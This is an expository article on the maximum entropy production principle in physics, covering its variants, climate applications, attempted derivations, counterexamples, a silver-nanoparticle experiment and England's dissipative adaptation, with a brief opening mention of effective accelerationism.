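# The maximum entropy production principle and the thermodynamic argument for accelerating AI

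## What the principle says and where it came from

The maximum entropy production principle (MaxEP) is a disputed hypothesis in physics about systems kept away from equilibrium by a continuing supply of energy or matter, such as a planet's atmosphere or a pan of water on a stove. According to the hypothesis, such a system settles into the state, or takes the path, that produces entropy fastest within its constraints. Climate scientists have used it to estimate how much heat winds and ocean currents carry towards the poles, and some physicists consider it a general law of evolution. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began in 2022 and favours the fastest possible technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence. It makes a claim similar to MaxEP and infers from it that thermodynamics favours the growth of intelligence. MaxEP predates e/acc, and the name covers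 several hypotheses.

### Entropy production and steady states

A body at absolute temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it takes in a small amount of heat Q, and loses Q/T when it gives up the same amount. Heat passing from a hot body to a cold one therefore adds more entropy to the cold body than it removes from the hot one. More generally, by the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of everything involved in a process never falls. The law does not determine how fast entropy grows, and MaxEP is an attempt to predict that rate.

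Heat flow can often be calculated without a new principle. In a copper bar, it follows from the known conductivity of copper. An atmosphere, where storms and water vapour carry heat, has no such constant. Lorenz (2025) points out in *The Lucky Engine* that nobody can deduce a unique heat flow from first principles even for a pure fluid on a smooth rotating planet.

Physicists write the entropy production rate, σ, as a sum of flows, each multiplied by the force that drives it:

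σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + … = ΣJX ≥ 0

A flow J may be an electric current or heat, and the force X is the imbalance that drives it. For heat flowing at a rate F, the force is 1/T_cold − 1/T_hot, so the rate of entropy production is σ = F(1/T_cold − 1/T_hot). For a current through a resistor, the force is the voltage divided by the temperature.

Most versions of MaxEP concern a steady state, in which energy or matter keeps flowing through a system while its large-scale properties stay constant. If a copper bar joins a furnace to a tub of ice, the temperature at each point along it eventually stops changing. Heat still flows through the bar and produces entropy, so σ is above zero, but the bar's own entropy stays constant because all the new entropy passes into the surroundings. Ozawa, Ohmura and colleagues (2003), in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and the Global Climate System*, stress that σ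 is therefore a property of the system and its surroundings together.

### Several principles under one name

*Fact-Checking Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production Principle beyond the Linear Regime* (Polettini, 2013) lists five meanings of MaxEP, which differ in what they vary, what they hold fixed and even their purpose.

The narrowest and least controversial version comes from Hans Ziegler, who worked on the mechanics of materials. Suppose that the forces X on a piece of material are fixed, and that its entropy production is a known function σ(J) of the flows J. This function must equal ΣJX. With one flow and one force, only one non-zero flow satisfies this condition. With two flows, infinitely many combinations satisfy it, and in the simplest case they form an ellipse. Under Ziegler's principle, the actual flows are the combination with the highest σ. The principle concerns the law that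 connects flow and force at one place in the material, not the state that the whole system eventually reaches.

When σ(J) is quadratic, the recipe gives familiar results such as Ohm's law for currents and Fourier's law for heat, as Martyushev and Seleznev (2013) show in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*. Polettini proves the principle for this linear regime, in which flows are proportional to forces, but disputes it outside that regime. Engineers also use the principle as a working method. *Gradient dynamics and entropy production maximization* (Janečka and Pavelka, 2016) sets out a procedure in which the modeller specifies how a material stores energy and produces entropy, then maximises entropy production to obtain the material's equations. Because the modeller chooses the entropy production function, a good fit is evidence for that choice more than for any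 tendency in nature. Martyushev and Seleznev add that once the law has been derived, σ may change in any way as the system evolves.

Garth Paltridge, a climate scientist, arrived at a different principle in 1975, more or less by trial and error. He varied temperature, cloud cover and the heat flows between latitude zones, while holding the incoming sunlight fixed and requiring each zone's energy to balance. Among the steady states that met these conditions, the real climate resembled the one with the largest σ from heat transport. Paltridge's claim is about states and uses a total over the whole planet, whereas Ziegler's applies at a single point.

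It is unclear why maximising the total should work. Martyushev and Seleznev suggest that it amounts to maximising locally when the system is linear, meaning that flows are proportional to forces, and that Paltridge succeeded because the climate model was close to linear. Ozawa and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation. They attribute the maximum to turbulence, which is nonlinear, and argue that a linear system has only one steady state, so there are no alternatives to select from. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "linear" refers to the averaged climate in one and to the underlying motion of the fluid in the other.

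A related version applies to systems with a few possible steady states. In a layer of fluid heated from below, for example, heat can move upwards by conduction, or the fluid can circulate in convection cells, which carry more heat. Sawada, Daigaku and Toma (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics*, generalise from such cases to claim that, far from equilibrium, the structure that produces the most entropy among the possible modes becomes stable. They extend this rule to the origin and evolution of life. Bruers, in *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles*, knows of no general proof of this version and reports cases in which it fails.

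Rod Swenson's "law of maximum entropy production" goes furthest. In *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) state that a system takes whichever available route, or combination of routes, uses up the driving imbalance and produces entropy at the fastest rate the constraints allow. The rule is supposed to hold at every moment, near equilibrium or far from it, and they treat natural selection in biology as a possible special case. It can conflict with Paltridge's version, because a system that takes the fastest route at each moment may end in a steady state with a lower σ than one it could have reached by starting more slowly.

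Martyushev and Seleznev have tried to unify the field with one statement. They say that a system develops on several levels, and that at each level it responds to a cause in the way that maximises local entropy production under the given external constraints. They use "cause" and "response" in place of "force" and "flow". Their example is a crystal growing from a solution. Heat and matter flow around the crystal as Ziegler's principle requires. When the crystal passes a certain size, its regular polyhedral shape becomes unstable and it grows branches, which they say also maximises local entropy production.

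Martyushev and Seleznev restrict the principle to complex systems, which they define as those whose total entropy production is not the sum of the entropy productions of their parts. This excludes many published counterexamples, which involve simple sets of chemical reactions, but anyone applying the principle must first decide whether a given system counts as complex. They say the principle would be refuted if the most probable next state of a complex system at a branching point were the one with the least entropy production. They also expect the principle to become basic to the study of economic and social systems, but offer no calculation to support this.

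### Prigogine's minimum

In 1947 the chemist Ilya Prigogine published a theorem that looks like the reverse of the maximum entropy production principle. Near equilibrium, a system under fixed constraints ends in the steady state with the *least* entropy production. Bruers illustrates it with two resistors, at the same temperature, in series across a battery. The battery fixes the total voltage and the resistances are known constants, so only the split of the voltage between the resistors can vary. If their currents differ, charge builds up at the junction and shifts the split until the currents match. The entropy production, σ, falls throughout.

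When the resistors are connected in parallel, the battery fixes the voltage across each one, and the same physics yields a maximum. Among all pairs of currents that would turn all the supplied work into heat, the actual pair has the highest σ. The other pairs are hypothetical, and the circuit never passes through them. This maximum is therefore a way to calculate the currents, whereas Prigogine's minimum describes how a system changes over time.

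In Polettini's more general account, Prigogine's theorem takes the laws of response as given and varies the currents, whereas Ziegler's principle takes the steady state as given and varies the laws of response. *Entropy Production and Morphological Transitions in Nonequilibrium Processes* (2010), the summary of a doctoral dissertation, applies the two in sequence. Flows first form as Ziegler's principle requires. Then, if some of the forces are free to change, the flows weaken them, the weaker forces reduce the flows, and σ falls to Prigogine's minimum.

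The theorem does not apply to Paltridge's version either. It assumes that flows are proportional to forces, with known coefficients, and this assumption fails in turbulence. Ozawa and colleagues therefore expect entropy production to be at a minimum in a fluid too calm for convection or turbulence, and at a maximum once turbulence has fully developed.

### A two-zone climate

An invented example shows how Paltridge's version yields a number. Divide a planet into two zones of equal area, the tropics and the poles. The tropics absorb 300 watts of sunlight per square metre and the poles 150. Each zone radiates 203.3 + 2.09T watts per square metre to space, where T is its temperature in °C, and winds and currents carry a heat flow F from the tropics to the poles. In a steady state, gains and losses balance in both zones:

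300 − F = 203.3 + 2.09 T_tropics

150 + F = 203.3 + 2.09 T_poles

There are three unknowns and two equations, so every F from 0 to 75 gives a possible climate. Converting the temperatures to kelvin and applying σ = F(1/T_poles − 1/T_tropics) gives:

| Heat flow F (W/m²) | Tropics (°C) | Poles (°C) | σ (mW per m² per K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | −26 | 0 |
| 20 | 37 | −16 | 13.2 |
| 37.5 | 28 | −8 | 16.8 |
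| 55 | 20 | 1 | 13.1 |
| 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

σ is zero at F = 0, where the temperature difference is large but no heat flows, and at F = 75, where the large flow has erased the difference. It peaks very near F = 37.5, so MaxEP predicts tropics at about 28 °C and poles at about −8 °C.

The calculation uses neither the density of the air nor the speed of the planet's rotation. At the peak, the flow is about 1.05 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between the zones. This is half of the 2.09 in the radiation formula, and it stays at approximately half whatever the amount of sunlight. The predicted strength of the circulation therefore depends on how steeply a zone's radiation to space rises with its temperature.

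The σ in the table also leaves out the entropy produced when the planet absorbs sunlight. Sunlight has the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, while the planet is near 280 K. At the peak of the example, absorption produces about 1,480 in the table's units, nearly ninety times the 16.8 from heat transport by the winds. Including it moves the maximum of total σ to F = 75, where the tropics and the poles have the same temperature, unlike on Earth.

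Christopher Essex raised this objection against Paltridge in 1984, and it has been a central one ever since. Ozawa and colleagues estimate that the absorption of sunlight accounts for more than 90% of Earth's entropy production, and turbulent heat transport for about 5%. They defend the omission of absorption by arguing that it is a linear process (the incoming flux times the material's absorptivity) with no feedback to adjust it. This argument is persuasive for bare rock but less so for a planet whose clouds, ice and vegetation alter how much sunlight it absorbs. Ozawa and colleagues acknowledge that plants can do this over long periods, and cloud cover is one of the unknowns in Paltridge's model.

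The same difficulty arises outside climate science. Bruers finds the choice of which entropy production to maximise somewhat arbitrary, and Han and colleagues insist that any such principle must specify whether it means the entropy produced in the system, in its energy source or in both. If only one choice of boundary gives the observed climate, that choice needs a justification other than the fact that it matches observations.

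### Earth, Titan and Mars

Paltridge's 1975 model had ten zones and one equation too few to determine the temperature, cloud cover and heat transport in each. Maximizing σ supplied the missing condition, and the resulting curves for all three quantities were close to the observed ones from pole to pole. Ozawa and colleagues call the agreement remarkable, but they show it as plotted curves and don't quantify the error. They call the agreement reasonable for the global maps from Paltridge's 1978 version, which had 400 boxes. The results also depended on empirical formulas for radiation, and in 1975 Paltridge used observations to split the heat transport between air and ocean. Later models in the same line also gave quite accurate vertical temperature profiles, according to Niven's (2009) survey in *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System*.

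A match on one planet could be luck, so the results for other bodies mattered. Climate modellers generally assume that an atmosphere transports more heat when its pressure is higher. Titan, Saturn's largest moon, rotates slowly and has a denser atmosphere than the Earth's, so heat should spread across it easily. On that reasoning, Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues (2000), in *Latitudinal Temperature Contrasts on Titan and the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production*, estimated that temperatures at low and high latitudes should differ by around 0.01 K, but Voyager 1 data suggest a difference of about 3 K.

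Lorenz, Lunine and colleagues (2001) found in *Titan, Mars and Earth* that the pressure rule is wrong by orders of magnitude for Titan and Mars, and that maximum entropy production succeeds. A body as cold as Titan radiates only slightly more for each degree of warming, so the principle predicts a weak circulation. Lorenz gives the heat transport as roughly 0.01 watts per square metre per degree on Titan and 1 on Earth.

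Mars fits the principle less neatly. Earlier models gave its thin atmosphere a very small heat transport, and then had to hold the winter poles at the freezing point of carbon dioxide. Ozawa and colleagues report that the total transport comes close to the MaxEP value when it includes the heat released by carbon dioxide freezing at the poles. The principle thus matches the total but does not predict that freezing would account for so much of it.

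MaxEP cannot hold on Mercury, because the atmosphere is too thin to move the heat that the maximum requires. Lorenz now says that a planet can reach the maximum only if at least one available pattern of circulation loses little enough energy to friction. Whether such a pattern exists depends on the density of the atmosphere and the rotation of the planet, which the two-zone calculation ignores. Lorenz also accepts that it is open to question whether the two-zone results support MaxEP. More than two decades after the Titan paper, and after Roderick Dewar's attempt at a derivation, Lorenz concludes that the idea "has yet to find a secure footing".

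## Derivations, counterexamples and a laboratory test

The matches with planetary temperatures don't explain why an atmosphere should maximise anything. An explanation would have to start from the motion of molecules, and Roderick Dewar attempted one in two influential papers, published in 2003 and 2005. He used maximum entropy inference (MaxEnt), a method of reasoning that has a different purpose from MaxEP despite the similar name.

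MaxEnt, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, is a rule for assigning probabilities when information is incomplete. Of the distributions that fit the known facts, it picks the one with the largest value of −Σ p ln p, a measure of missing information. If nothing is known about a die, each face gets probability 1/6. If only the average roll is known, and it is 4.5, the probabilities rise exponentially from face one to face six. The entropy in MaxEnt measures what an observer does not know, whereas the entropy in MaxEP is thermodynamic.

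### From paths to a maximum

At equilibrium, MaxEnt reproduces the standard distributions of statistical physics. Dewar, in *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem*, applied it in 2003 to paths instead of states. A path, Γ, is a complete microscopic history of the system over a time τ. Dewar took as known the average energy and density at every point at the start, the average flows across the boundary during τ, and the conservation of energy and matter. Maximising −Σ p ln p under these constraints gives each path a probability

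p(Γ) ∝ exp(τσ(Γ)/2k_B)

apart from a factor that depends only on the path's two ends. Here σ(Γ) is the average rate of entropy production along the path, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A path that produces more entropy is therefore more probable. In the time-reversed path σ changes sign, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(τσ/k_B). This leads to the fluctuation theorem, an exact relation between the probability of a process, the probability of its time-reverse and the entropy produced. A process that produces 10 k_B of entropy, for example, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Physicists had already established the theorem for many systems by other means, so recovering it spoke for the method without vouching for the next step.

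That step goes from single paths to the behaviour of the whole system. It is needed because there may be very few paths that produce a lot of entropy, even if each one is probable. Dewar released the averages that the first calculation had held fixed, kept only the real external constraints, and maximised the path entropy again. If fluctuations are ignored, this entropy is roughly ln W, where W is the number of paths that have the average entropy production. Dewar then assumed that W grows with entropy production, which would make the state with the most paths also the one with the highest entropy production.

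Bruers (2007), in *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory*, tested the assumption on a simple model in which material hops between sites in a random direction at every time step. The assumption fails there because the number of paths, W, falls as entropy production, σ, rises. For example, ten hops that can each go left or right make 1,024 possible paths. Of these, 252 have five hops each way and no net flow, ten have nine hops to the right and one to the left, and only one has all ten to the right. Entropy production grows with the net flow, so few paths have high entropy production. Near equilibrium, Dewar's procedure therefore leads to Prigogine's minimum entropy production in this model.

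In the 2005 paper, Dewar took a different approach, aiming to derive Ziegler's principle. He approximated the probabilities of the possible flows by a bell curve centred on the average flow, F, and combined it with the fluctuation theorem to find how force depends on flow. In *Comments on a derivation and application of the "maximum entropy production" principle*, Grinstein and Linsker (2007) pointed out an error: a bell curve is a good approximation near its centre, but the fluctuation theorem compares a flow with its exact reverse, and both can lie near the centre only if F is close to zero. They illustrated the error with a one-flow model adapted from Bruers, in which F is a fraction of the largest possible flow. The true force is proportional to arctanh F, whereas Dewar's formula gives F/(1 − F²). At F = 0.1 these are 0.100 and 0.101, but at F = 0.9 they are 1.47 and 4.74. The derivation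 therefore works only near equilibrium, where Ziegler's principle was already well supported.

Dewar also claimed in 2003 that MaxEP explains self-organized criticality, the tendency of slowly fed systems such as sandpiles to produce avalanches of every size. His argument requires fluctuations that become infinite as the feeding slows, but this result depends on a similar approximation. Grinstein and Linsker show that the fluctuations stay finite when the calculation includes the higher-order terms that Dewar dropped.

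Applying the method to climate raises a separate difficulty. Dewar argued that the method answers Essex's objection about sunlight, because if sunlight is imposed as a constraint, only the entropy production of matter remains to be maximised. But treating sunlight as a constraint is a choice, and Dewar acknowledged that a calculation for matter and radiation together would be a fuller test. Paltridge's principle maximises only part of the total entropy production, and Bruers considers it different in kind from anything Dewar derived and calls it an unproven hypothesis.

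Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, disputed an earlier step, the path probabilities. Dewar's constraints cover only the starting state and the average flows, so two paths that agree on these get the same probability, even if one fluctuates far more in between. Paquette's example is a small particle jostled by surrounding molecules. If it starts and ends at rest, its net gain of energy is zero, whether it barely moved in the meantime or sped up enormously and stopped again. Dewar's formula treats both histories as equally likely, but in the standard equation for such a particle, the probability falls exponentially with the square of the peak momentum.

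Dewar could fix this by adding a constraint that describes how the particle moves, having already written in 2003 that a failed prediction signals a missing constraint. Paquette would reply that physicists know of no general principle for choosing the constraints outside equilibrium and the linear regime close to it. A later derivation from MaxEnt is more modest. *Jaynes’ MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (Niven, 2009) describes it as conditional and local, and the derivation does not obviously extend to a maximum over a whole planet.

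### A law of nature or a rule of inference

Dewar (2009), in *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, tentatively gave up the idea that MaxEP is a physical principle. On this view, MaxEP is MaxEnt applied to systems out of equilibrium, and MaxEnt "passively translates physical assumptions into macroscopic predictions". A failed prediction therefore refutes the assumptions but not the rule. The prediction for Mercury, for instance, would have failed because the calculation left out the density of the air. Dewar concedes that nobody has rigorously shown MaxEP and MaxEnt to be equivalent far from equilibrium. Dyke and Kleidon (2010), in *The Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, also treat MaxEP as an inference procedure and attribute its accurate predictions to that.

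On the inference reading, a failed prediction shows only that a constraint was missing, so no observation can count against the rule. Seleznev and Martyushev (2011) press this objection in *Fluctuations, Trajectory Entropy, and Ziegler's Maximum Entropy Production*. They argue that researchers who already know the answer can adjust the constraints until the method yields it. When the answer is unknown, they say, an experienced scientist can obtain any result he or she prefers, if necessary by replacing −Σ p ln p with one of the many other measures of information.

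Dewar's defenders could answer that nobody expects an experiment to refute the rules of probability either, and that an inference rule only has to be useful. But the usefulness of MaxEnt out of equilibrium is also in dispute. In *On the relevance of the maximum entropy principle in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Auletta, Rondoni and Vulpiani (2017) discuss several important cases in which MaxEnt gives wrong predictions, and attribute its success at equilibrium to fortunate features of equilibrium physics. Their examples require a detailed analysis of the dynamics. Dewar could again call the dynamics a missing constraint, but MaxEP was attractive because it was supposed to give predictions without them. And if MaxEP is an inference rule, it is a way to make estimates and doesn't describe a tendency in nature.

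Seleznev and Martyushev prefer to regard MaxEP as a law generalised from experiments, like the second law of thermodynamics. It would extend the second law by requiring entropy production to be as large as possible, not just positive. They want to test it on simple, well-understood laboratory systems. They argue that mathematical models cannot refute it, because a model is only a crude picture of nature, and that climates and organisms are too complex to count for or against it. Excluding climates removes the principle's best-known successes, Earth, Titan and Mars, from the evidence.

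Their condition for refuting MaxEP is also lenient, because it requires the regime with the *least* entropy production to be the most probable. In a system with three possible regimes, the one with intermediate entropy production could occur every time and MaxEP would still not count as refuted.

### Counterexamples and the range of the principle

In *Testing entropy production hypotheses in non-linear steady states*, Bruers (2007) built a chemical model based on a food web. A source substance turns into a resource, a "consumer" substance grows by using up the resource, and a "predator" grows by using up both. All of them eventually become waste. The concentrations of source and waste stay fixed, and the total entropy production is the net flow from source to waste multiplied by the driving force between them. As the supply of the source increases, the system passes through several kinds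 of steady state. In one comparison, the more stable of two stable states produces less entropy, contrary to the hypothesis that the most stable state produces the most entropy.

Paltridge's version also fails for this model. When Bruers treated the reactions between resource and waste as a black box and maximised their entropy production, the result did not match the stable states given by the reaction equations. Bruers doubts that some law of large numbers would make the principle hold in a system with more than the model's three varying concentrations, such as an atmosphere, because the steady states would still be sensitive to the reaction rates. Bruers knows of no real chemical system that behaves like the model, but the model breaks no known law. If no such system could exist in nature, that would be a new law.

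Polettini attacks Ziegler's principle with an example that needs almost no mathematics. Water flows smoothly through one pipe and turbulently through another, and the pipes have nothing to do with each other. The driving force, which is proportional to the loss of pressure, grows as the flow J₁ in the smooth pipe and as the square of the flow, J₂², in the turbulent one. Total entropy production is therefore

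σ = aJ₁² + bJ₂³

with a and b constant. Ziegler's principle makes each force equal to the slope of σ with respect to its flow, multiplied by a factor λ that both pipes share. The slopes are 2aJ₁ and 3bJ₂², so the smooth pipe needs λ = 1/2 and the turbulent pipe needs λ = 1/3. No single value works.

Polettini adds a model in which a system jumps at random among three states. Beyond the linear regime, Ziegler's principle requires certain relations between the coefficients that connect forces and currents, and this very simple system violates them. Polettini also considers networks, such as electrical circuits, in which the currents entering and leaving each junction must balance. Given that balance, maximising entropy production yields correct relations between overall currents and forces, but it does not explain how the balance arises. In the linear networks Polettini considers, Prigogine's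 principle of minimum entropy production explains it.

Ross, Corlan and Müller published a broader objection in 2012, directed at a proposed principle of maximum *local* entropy production. They argued that a deterministic set of reactions needs no additional principle and leaves no room for one, because the rate equations already determine what happens. Martyushev and Seleznev reply that classical mechanics is also deterministic, yet physicists gained a great deal by adding variational principles such as least action to Newton's laws. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because least action gives the same predictions as Newton's laws, whereas the complaint against MaxEP is that its predictions differ from those of the rate equations.

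Martyushev and Seleznev's main defence is that the principle doesn't apply to the counterexamples. They say Ziegler's version requires matter to be near equilibrium at each point, entropy production to be a known, varying function of the flows, and flows and forces to match one-to-one. The system must also be complex in their sense, and the two pipes are not, because σ splits into a separate term for each pipe. They call such systems compound, and observe that a good chemist or radio engineer could design one whose entropy production behaves in any desired way.

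For Ziegler's version, an engineer can largely state this range in advance, by writing σ as a function of the flows and checking whether it separates before comparing any prediction with an experiment. Martyushev and Seleznev's reply to Polettini's other work is weaker. They complain that critics forget that entropy production can never be negative, but Polettini derives the possibility of negative values from Ziegler's own rule and takes this as a sign that the rule has failed.

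The boundary of their generalised principle is much harder to find. They describe a complex system as one whose properties are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to deduce from its parts, and they treat reactions with known, unchanging rates as compound because the rates determine everything. In Bruers's model, though, every reaction alters concentrations on which others depend, so the reactions are hardly independent. If being able to calculate a system's behaviour disqualifies it, then the principle applies only where no calculation can check it, and only experiments could test it.

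### Silver particles in alcohol

Han and colleagues reported such an experiment in 2026. They suspended silver nanowires or flakes in isopropanol, in a vial with two steel needles 6 millimetres apart, and connected the vial to a voltage source through a resistor. The electric field polarises the particles, which can form a conducting chain between the needles. As the chain forms, the sample's resistance drops and the current rises. Nearly all the electrical power becomes heat, so dividing the power by the temperature gives the entropy production rate, and the theoretical maximum can be calculated from the circuit diagram. Few earlier tests of MaxEP determined both quantities so precisely.

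In one run with nanowires, the source supplied 18 volts and the series resistor was 15.9 kilohms. If the sample had no resistance at all, the total power would be 18²/15,900 watts, or 20.4 milliwatts. The heat released inside the sample behaves differently. It peaks at 5.1 milliwatts, when the sample and the resistor have equal resistance, and then falls:

| Sample resistance | Heat in sample (mW) | Heat in resistor (mW) | Total (mW) |
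|---|---|---|---|
| 159 kΩ | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 15.9 kΩ | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 1.59 kΩ | 1.7 | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| 159 Ω | 0.2 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

"Maximum entropy production" therefore refers to two different states of the same circuit, depending on whether the boundary encloses only the sample or also the resistor. Bruers had found the same ambiguity in 2007 in a chain of two flows. Maximising the entropy production of the unknown link alone gives it the same conductance as the known link, while maximising the total makes the unknown link's conductance infinite.

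The 18-volt run settled where the two resistances were about equal and stayed there until the measurement ended after some 5,000 seconds. It had reached the maximum for the sample but only half the maximum for the whole circuit. Silver flakes, which make better chains, reached the other end of the table, with the total close to its maximum and the sample producing very little heat. Han and colleagues describe these as successive stages of one evolution that ends at the maximum for the whole circuit. Someone arguing for the sample's maximum could equally cite the nanowires.

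Han and colleagues list 21 runs with flakes, at 45 to 100 volts. The final current averaged 0.966 of the theoretical maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.033, and since the voltage was fixed, the same fraction applies to total entropy production. The list contains only runs in which a chain formed. Some nanowire samples never formed one, even under nominally identical conditions, because the particles sank to the bottom first, and flakes did not assemble below about 40 volts. They conclude that the maximisation is probabilistic and needs a strong enough driving force. The 0.966 average measures how well a chain conducts once it exists, and without a failure rate, which they do not give, it is unclear how reliably the system reaches its maximum.

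The result is also less striking than it looks. A current at 0.966 of the maximum means that the sample had about 3.5% of the resistance of the series resistor. Any good conductor between the needles would carry a similar current, and a copper wire would carry more.

The competition experiments come closer to a test of selection. Han and colleagues connected two nominally identical flake samples in parallel, so both always had the same voltage across them. In a run at 80 volts, the current through one sample jumped after about 20 seconds, while the current through the other fell almost to zero and stayed there. In 14 of the 15 runs they list, only one sample ended up conducting. At 300 volts both conducted, carrying 0.540 and 0.439 of the maximum current. The total current averaged 0.976 of the maximum, with a standard deviation of 0.015, which is too close to the single-sample figure to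 show that competition raises entropy production. In another run the conducting chain broke, probably because of heat at the contacts between particles, and the other sample began conducting instead.

Han and colleagues interpret this as the selection of the most efficient path, and extend the idea to natural selection and even the growth of civilizations. But they explain the mechanism without such a law. By chance, a chain forms slightly earlier in one vial. Its low resistance pulls down the voltage across both vials, and the field in the other becomes too weak to assemble a chain. Timing therefore determines which vial gets the chain, and nobody measured whether the other would eventually have made a better conductor. Han and colleagues acknowledge that two chains side by side would pass slightly more current than one, so competition keeps the current slightly below its possible maximum.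 For typical chains the difference would be about 1%, smaller than the scatter between runs.

The experiment shows with unusual precision that a driven system can build a structure that raises total dissipation, and that this structure can deprive a competing one of power. But it is weak evidence for a general law, because electrostatics and Ohm's law predict the same outcome. Total dissipation rises only because the source holds the voltage fixed. With a fixed current I through a sample of resistance R, the heat is I²R, so a better chain would produce less of it. The flake samples come close to a fixed current late in each run, when the series resistor almost entirely determines the current, and their own entropy production falls as the chain improves.

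## Jeremy England's dissipative adaptation

The silver chains formed because an outside source kept doing work on the particles. The physicist Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a general theory of such changes in papers from 2012 onwards. He proposed that matter under an outside drive, such as light, shaking or an oscillating force, can drift towards arrangements whose formation absorbed and dissipated a lot of work. He called this dissipative adaptation. England started from the fluctuation theorem, which is exact, and added a hypothesis about which outcomes are likely. He did not assume that anything reaches a maximum.

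### A process and its reverse

In 1999 Gavin Crooks derived the form of the theorem that England uses. It applies to a system that exchanges heat with a large body at a fixed temperature T, known as a heat bath, while an outside force does work on the system. For any microscopic path,

P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/k_BT)

where Q is the heat that the system releases into the bath along the path. Q/T is the entropy that this heat adds to the bath. The relation holds however strong or irregular the drive is, provided that the drive also runs backwards for the reversed path.

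The theorem compares a process only with its own reverse, so it cannot rank rival processes. Suppose that process A produces 10 k_B of entropy and happens once a second, while process B produces 20 k_B and happens once an hour:

| Process | Entropy produced | Happens | Its reverse happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 k_B | once a second | about once in 6 hours |
| B | 20 k_B | once an hour | about once in 55,000 years |

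A is about 22,000 times as frequent as its reverse, and B is about 485 million times as frequent as its reverse, yet A is 3,600 times as frequent as B. The extra entropy makes B harder to undo but does not make it happen sooner. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) likewise points out that, in England's theory, a path that absorbs work has an advantage over its own reverse, but not necessarily over a different path from the same starting point.

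### The cost of making a copy

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, first applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves, and derived a lower limit on the heat they must release. In its simplest form, the limit requires each act of copying to produce entropy of at least ln(g/δ), in units of k_B, where g is the rate at which the replicator makes copies and δ is the rate at which a copy falls apart. If a molecule copies itself once an hour and a copy lasts a century on average, g/δ is about 877,000 and the minimum is 13.7 k_B. If a copy lasted ten times as long, the minimum would rise by 2.3 k_B. England compared the limit with data on real organisms, including the bacterium *E. coli*, and found that it is large enough to be relevant to them.

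Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the underlying relation using deterministic instead of random dynamics, and judged that England's analysis rests on credible physical principles. One consequence, in Ruelle's summary, is that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. It may not do so, because the relation sets only a minimum on the heat a replicator must release, and one that releases far more can still grow slowly.

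A later paper, *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), disputes the limit itself. It extends England's calculation from one replicator becoming two to any number of replicators, and reports that the extended limit is thermodynamically inconsistent. One difficulty is that the reverse of copying is, strictly, two replicators merging into one, whereas England's δ describes a single offspring falling apart. If the offspring falls apart by some other chemical route, growth and decay are separate processes, and Crooks's theorem does not connect their rates. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) uses the merger as the reverse, and notes that its expression for the entropy therefore differs from England's earlier one.

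### Comparing two outcomes

The main subject of the 2016 paper is a question that matters more for evolution. If a driven system starts in state I, is it more likely to be in state II or state III after a certain time? To compare them, one applies the theorem to both transitions and divides one result by the other. For processes A and B this gives

ln(rate of A / rate of B) = ln(reverse rate of A / reverse rate of B) + (10 − 20)

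or 8.2 = 18.2 − 10. The −10 is B's advantage from producing more entropy. A still wins, because its reverse is about 79 million times as frequent as B's.

The general formula has the same structure with two further terms:

ln(P_II / P_III) = −Δ ln⟨p_f/p_bz⟩ + ln(R_II / R_III) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

P_II and P_III are the probabilities of the two outcomes, and Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

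The first term measures how far each outcome is from thermal equilibrium. Each outcome covers many microscopic arrangements, whose actual probabilities are p_f and whose probabilities at equilibrium would be p_bz. The average ratio of p_f to p_bz is 1 if the two agree and larger if they don't, so this term favours the outcome closer to equilibrium. England's 2015 version of the formula has the energy of the end state in place of this term. The 2016 version instead includes the free energy of the end state, the part of its energy that can do work, in the definition of dissipated work.

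R is the probability of returning to the start by the reverse of a typical path. An outcome is more likely when it is easier to undo because a low barrier speeds up transitions in both directions. An arrangement that takes many difficult steps to reach also takes many to leave by the same route.

Ψ is the average dissipated work divided by k_BT, and the claim that dissipation favours an outcome rests on this term. Φ corrects for how much the dissipated work varies between paths, and the net effect is Ψ − Φ. If every path to an outcome dissipates 10 k_BT, then Ψ is 10, Φ is zero and the net effect is 10. If half the paths dissipate nothing and half dissipate 20 k_BT, Ψ is still 10, but Φ is 9.3 and the net effect falls to 0.7. Reliable dissipation therefore favours an outcome much more than erratic dissipation with the same average.

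The derivation assumes a heat bath at one constant temperature, only weakly coupled to the system, and a separate drive that does work on the system. The drive must look the same when time runs backwards, and last long enough that the details of the system's starting state no longer affect its behavior. The averages cover only typical paths, those that would occur in a realistic number of repetitions. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a seed in a pot. In a million trials, nobody would see a full-grown plant assemble itself in the last ten seconds, so the calculation can leave such paths out.

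Even so, the formula is hard to use for forecasting. Finding the reversal probabilities requires knowing the rates of all the transitions the system can make. At that point, as Perunov and colleagues admit, "we may as well run a fully detailed microscopic simulation". They instead offer a new interpretation of outcomes and illustrate it with two models simple enough to solve.

In one model, a particle sits in the middle of three positions in a row, with equal barriers on both sides. An external drive makes the energy of the left position and the height of the left barrier rise and fall together. With barriers of 10 k_BT, the particle is 148 times as likely to hop left as right at the most favourable moment of the cycle, and about 27 times as likely on average. A typical hop to the left releases 5 k_BT of heat and a hop to the right releases none. The likelier hop releases more heat here because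 Perunov and colleagues chose a drive that makes the two return hops equally easy. They call the idea that probability always flows towards greater dissipation "too simple to be true in general".

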